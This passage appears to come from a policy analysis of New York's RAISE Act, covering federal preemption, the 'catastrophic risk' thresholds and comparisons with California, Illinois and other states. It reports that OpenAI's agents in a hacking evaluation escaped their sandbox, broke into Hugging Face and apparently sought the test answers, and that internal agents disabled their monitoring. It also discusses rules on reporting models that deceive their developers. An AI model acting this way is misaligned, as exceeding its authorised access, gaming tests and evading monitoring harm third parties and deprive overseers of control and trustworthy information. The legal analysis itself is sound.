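President Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, while Hochul and the sponsors were negotiating. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, creates an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy, and threatens states with the loss of some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, so StateScoop overstates the order's effect when it describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws.

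DWT sets out two arguments the federal government could use against the RAISE Act. The first is that forcing a company to publish a safety framework is "compelled speech", which the First Amendment restricts. The second is that New York would in effect be deciding how a company manages a model it offers worldwide. This argument relies on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade with other states. It is harder to make now that the final text largely matches California's law, because the two states' duties seldom conflict.

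The dispute continued through 2026. At her September press conference, Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", and a White House official replied that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy, according to Spangler. In June, state lawmakers from around the country urged Congress to reject the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would override state AI laws. Attorney General James had also joined a bipartisan coalition against federal limits on state safeguards.

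Nobody appears to have challenged New York's law in court by early December 2026, although Berman and Oberfield had predicted challenges "early and often". A challenge might resemble the one in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in April 2026 over a law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the case. xAI argues that building a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado would force it to change what its model expresses, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. This argument fits New York's law less well, because that law requires developers to disclose how they manage risk but not to change what their models express.

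There are also practical reasons for the delay. The act's main duties have not yet taken effect, so a company would struggle to show that those duties had harmed it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies best placed to sue, have publicly supported the law.

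## What replaced "critical harm", and how other states define the harm

In the June 2025 text, critical harm was a kind of event, and whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing it was a separate question. The final text combines the two in the term catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a large disaster. A danger that nobody could have foreseen therefore falls outside the term. The text gives no probability at which a risk becomes material, so Labenz's question about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic is as hard to answer as it was before.

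### The two definitions compared

The right-hand column follows the bill in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Critical harm (June 2025 text) | Catastrophic risk (final text) |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | more than 50 |
| Money | at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
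| Can separate events add up? | yes | no, a single incident |
| Developer's activity | use, storage or release | development, storage, use or deployment |
| Link to the harm | caused or materially enabled | materially contributes |
| Weapons | creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Crimes by a model acting alone | any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | murder, assault, extortion or theft |
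| Cyberattack by a model acting alone | only if it would be such a crime | listed by name |
| Model evading control | not listed | listed |

The lower number of people widens the term, but the single-incident rule narrows it, and which matters more depends on the danger. A pathogen released in a train station does its damage in one incident, so the final text covers more such attacks than the June 2025 text did. Hacking and fraud tend to affect many victims over several weeks, so the state can no longer simply add up the losses. The final text does not define "incident", so a court would have to decide what counts as a single one.

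The weapons clause is narrower. The June 2025 text required only that the model materially enable someone to make or use a weapon. Now the model must give "expert-level assistance", which the text does not define. A chatbot could make an attack possible without giving expert-level help, by guiding a beginner through dozens of steps that any chemistry graduate knows.

A related exclusion covers information that the public can already get in much the same form from another source, as long as that source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company therefore cannot defend its model's answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers facts from forty published papers and arranges them into a workable plan. It probably should not apply, because the plan is not public even though every fact in it is, but a developer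 would certainly argue that it does.

The final text's list of crimes leaves out manslaughter and arson, while the June 2025 text covered reckless crimes in general. If a model running a factory without supervision recklessly caused an explosion, the attorney general would have to treat the explosion as an assault under the final text, which is possible because assault in New York includes some reckless injuries, or show that the model had evaded control.

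The test for a model acting alone has also changed. The June 2025 text required "no meaningful human intervention", while the final text requires no meaningful "oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model's conduct might now fall outside this clause if an employee watched its activity on a screen, even if they never stepped in. The clause still doesn't cover the criminal gang that uses a model to write malware but picks its own targets.

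Evading control is the broadest of the listed routes, because it requires neither a weapon nor a crime. Any large enough disaster counts if it follows a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. What counts as evasion is less clear. A model that copies itself to an outside server plainly qualifies, but one that misreads an instruction and wrecks a payment system may have only made a mistake while following instructions.

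The final text also drops the three-part rule on harm by another person. "Materially contributes" is probably an easier test to meet than "materially enabled", since a model can contribute to a harm that would have happened without it. This is worse on paper for companies that publish their models' weights, but it matters less in practice because the final text does not ban releasing a dangerous model, and a developer may still argue that someone else was responsible.

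Two further exclusions cover lawful activity by the federal government and harm involving other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The second exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

### The test cases under the final text

Case A, the chemical attack that seriously injures 70 people, now passes the threshold. The developer would have to report it if the model gave expert-level help that was not available in similar form elsewhere. If the help was more basic, the developer would not have to report the attack, whereas the June 2025 text would probably have required a report either way. A second attack that seriously injured 40 people would fall short of the threshold, because the state could not add its injuries to those from the first.

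Case B, the $1.2 billion stolen in thousands of thefts, has become harder for the state. Theft is on the list and money is property, but the loss must arise from a single incident. The attorney general could argue that one model carrying out one plan is one incident. The developer could answer that each victim lost money in a separate theft. That argument had little support in the June 2025 text but has some now. If a user had told the model to make money by any means, it would still be unclear whether that instruction was a meaningful human intervention.

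The final text settles only Case C, the cyberattack that cuts a company's share value by $2 billion. It explicitly excludes lost equity value from damage to property, so the $2 billion does not count. Stolen funds, destroyed data and repairs would together have to exceed $1 billion to meet the threshold.

### Critical safety incidents

Only two of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report involve catastrophic risk. The other two are unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, and for these an injury to one person is enough, even if it isn't serious. A developer that lost control of a model would therefore have to report the incident if someone broke an arm, but not if it caused $900 million of damage and no injuries, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

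Property damage counts only when a catastrophic risk has "materialized". The wording leaves some doubt about how much harm that takes. Suppose a model gives expert help in releasing a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and 20 people fall ill. The risk was large enough and some harm resulted, so a cautious developer would report it, but another could reasonably say that a risk of more than 50 casualties has not materialized until there are more than 50 casualties.

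The remaining kind, deception, requires no harm. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deceiving a user or another company does not count. The text also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, since otherwise a company would have to report every test that succeeded in eliciting deception.

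### Testing both texts on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. There are no reports of injuries, or of losses anywhere near $1 billion.

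Neither New York text was in effect at the time. If the June 2025 text had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. The agents acted on their own, beyond what anyone had asked of them, and OpenAI's technical controls failed. Both were on the bill's list of safety incidents, which had no exception for evaluations. The event also had to give "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, and an unsupervised attack on another company is strong evidence of that risk. OpenAI could have objected that five datasets fall far short of $1 billion, but the bill didn't require the harm to have occurred. The 72 hours would have started late, because OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion with its own testing until days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it.

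Under the final text, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the incident. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, which are two of the listed ways a catastrophic risk can arise, but the harm was far too small to qualify. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt.

The remaining category is deception. SB 53, whose wording New York copied, has an exclusion that applies only to this category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was measuring hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The better reason for leaving the break-in out is that exploiting a flaw in a developer's system is not obviously the same as deceiving the developer.

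A later disclosure fits this category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents hid what they were doing and the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, New York's final text would require a report even though nobody was harmed.

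California had to apply its own threshold to the hack because SB 53 had been in effect since January 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI also said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July he still thought the law was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

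OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and evaluate models. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford them. The concern is reasonable if the rules apply to every developer, but less so if they stay limited to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

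### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in under two older and more general laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under SB 53. The absence of one would be consistent with Snow's view that SB 53 did not require a report. However, the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, so the state can use it to sue over violations of other statutes.

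The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27. If true, this is stronger evidence against the narrow reporting rule than the break-in, which became public anyway. A rule that depends on injury lets the company decide whether to disclose incidents that cause none. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports.

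Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and orders to stop the practices. He summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That rule is stricter than anything in SB 53 or New York's final text, which both let developers choose their own safeguards. New York's attorney general could try a similar suit, because the final text preserves remedies under other laws.

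### Definitions in other states

By October 2026 three states had enacted frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers all three. The table draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026, and on law firms' summaries of the Illinois act.

| | People | Money | Listed routes | Legal consequence | Status |
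|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million | weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by a model, other grave harms to public safety | safety duties, including the ability to shut a model down | vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | same as New York's final text | published framework, incident reports within 15 days, penalties up to $1 million per violation | in effect since January 2026 |
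| Illinois SB 315 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | same as New York's final text | similar duties, reports within 72 hours, yearly outside audit | signed in July 2026, in effect from January 2027 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | weapons, crimes or cyberattacks by a model, loss of control | published framework, outside audit optional | pending in June 2026 |
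| Michigan HB 4668 | 100 | more than $1 billion | weapons, crimes or cyberattacks by a model | published framework, outside audit, developer decides whether to report incidents | pending in June 2026 |

The causal wording differs in a similar way. SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 text used "caused or materially enabled", while the three enacted laws use "materially contribute". CSIS describes the casualty thresholds as numbers of deaths, but the enacted laws also count serious injuries.

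California's threshold fell in the same way as New York's. An earlier draft of SB 53 applied to risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Another Assembly analysis lists later amendments that limited some reportable incidents to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York made much the same changes when it adopted California's text. It therefore took the 50-death threshold, and much of what weakened its law, from a compromise California had already negotiated.

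Illinois adopted a definition of catastrophic risk that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls "virtually identical" to the other two, but added stronger checks. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. They must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. New York's final text doesn't protect whistleblowers, which matters when only a company's own staff would know about an incident.

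Some accounts of these laws still contain errors. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, but Davis Wright Tremaine and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, both give 72 hours. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, however, contrasts Illinois's threshold of 50 people with a New York threshold of 100, which New York's final text had replaced more than three months before Illinois acted.

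Bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also cover harm to children, which is a larger departure than changing the numerical thresholds would be. A chatbot encouraging one teenager to self-harm would be terrible, but it would fall far below every threshold in the table.

The European Union's definition also covers much more than mass disasters. According to CSIS, its "serious incidents" include the death of one person, violations of fundamental rights, environmental damage and serious cybersecurity breaches. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious breach, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably be reportable there even if no one were injured.

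Illinois also had a bill, SB 3444, that used New York's old threshold of 100 people or $1 billion for the opposite purpose, to shield developers from liability. OpenAI backed the bill and later reportedly withdrew its support, while Anthropic opposed it.

New York's threshold defined the dangers that developers had to guard against, and victims kept whatever rights they had under other laws. When a liability shield uses the same threshold, victims of disasters that meet it may be unable to recover their losses. A developer could then be better off in court after an accident that injured 100 people than after one that injured 99. There is a case for limiting liability that could bankrupt a company, but in nuclear power, the usual US precedent, the limit comes with compulsory insurance and an industry-funded compensation fund.
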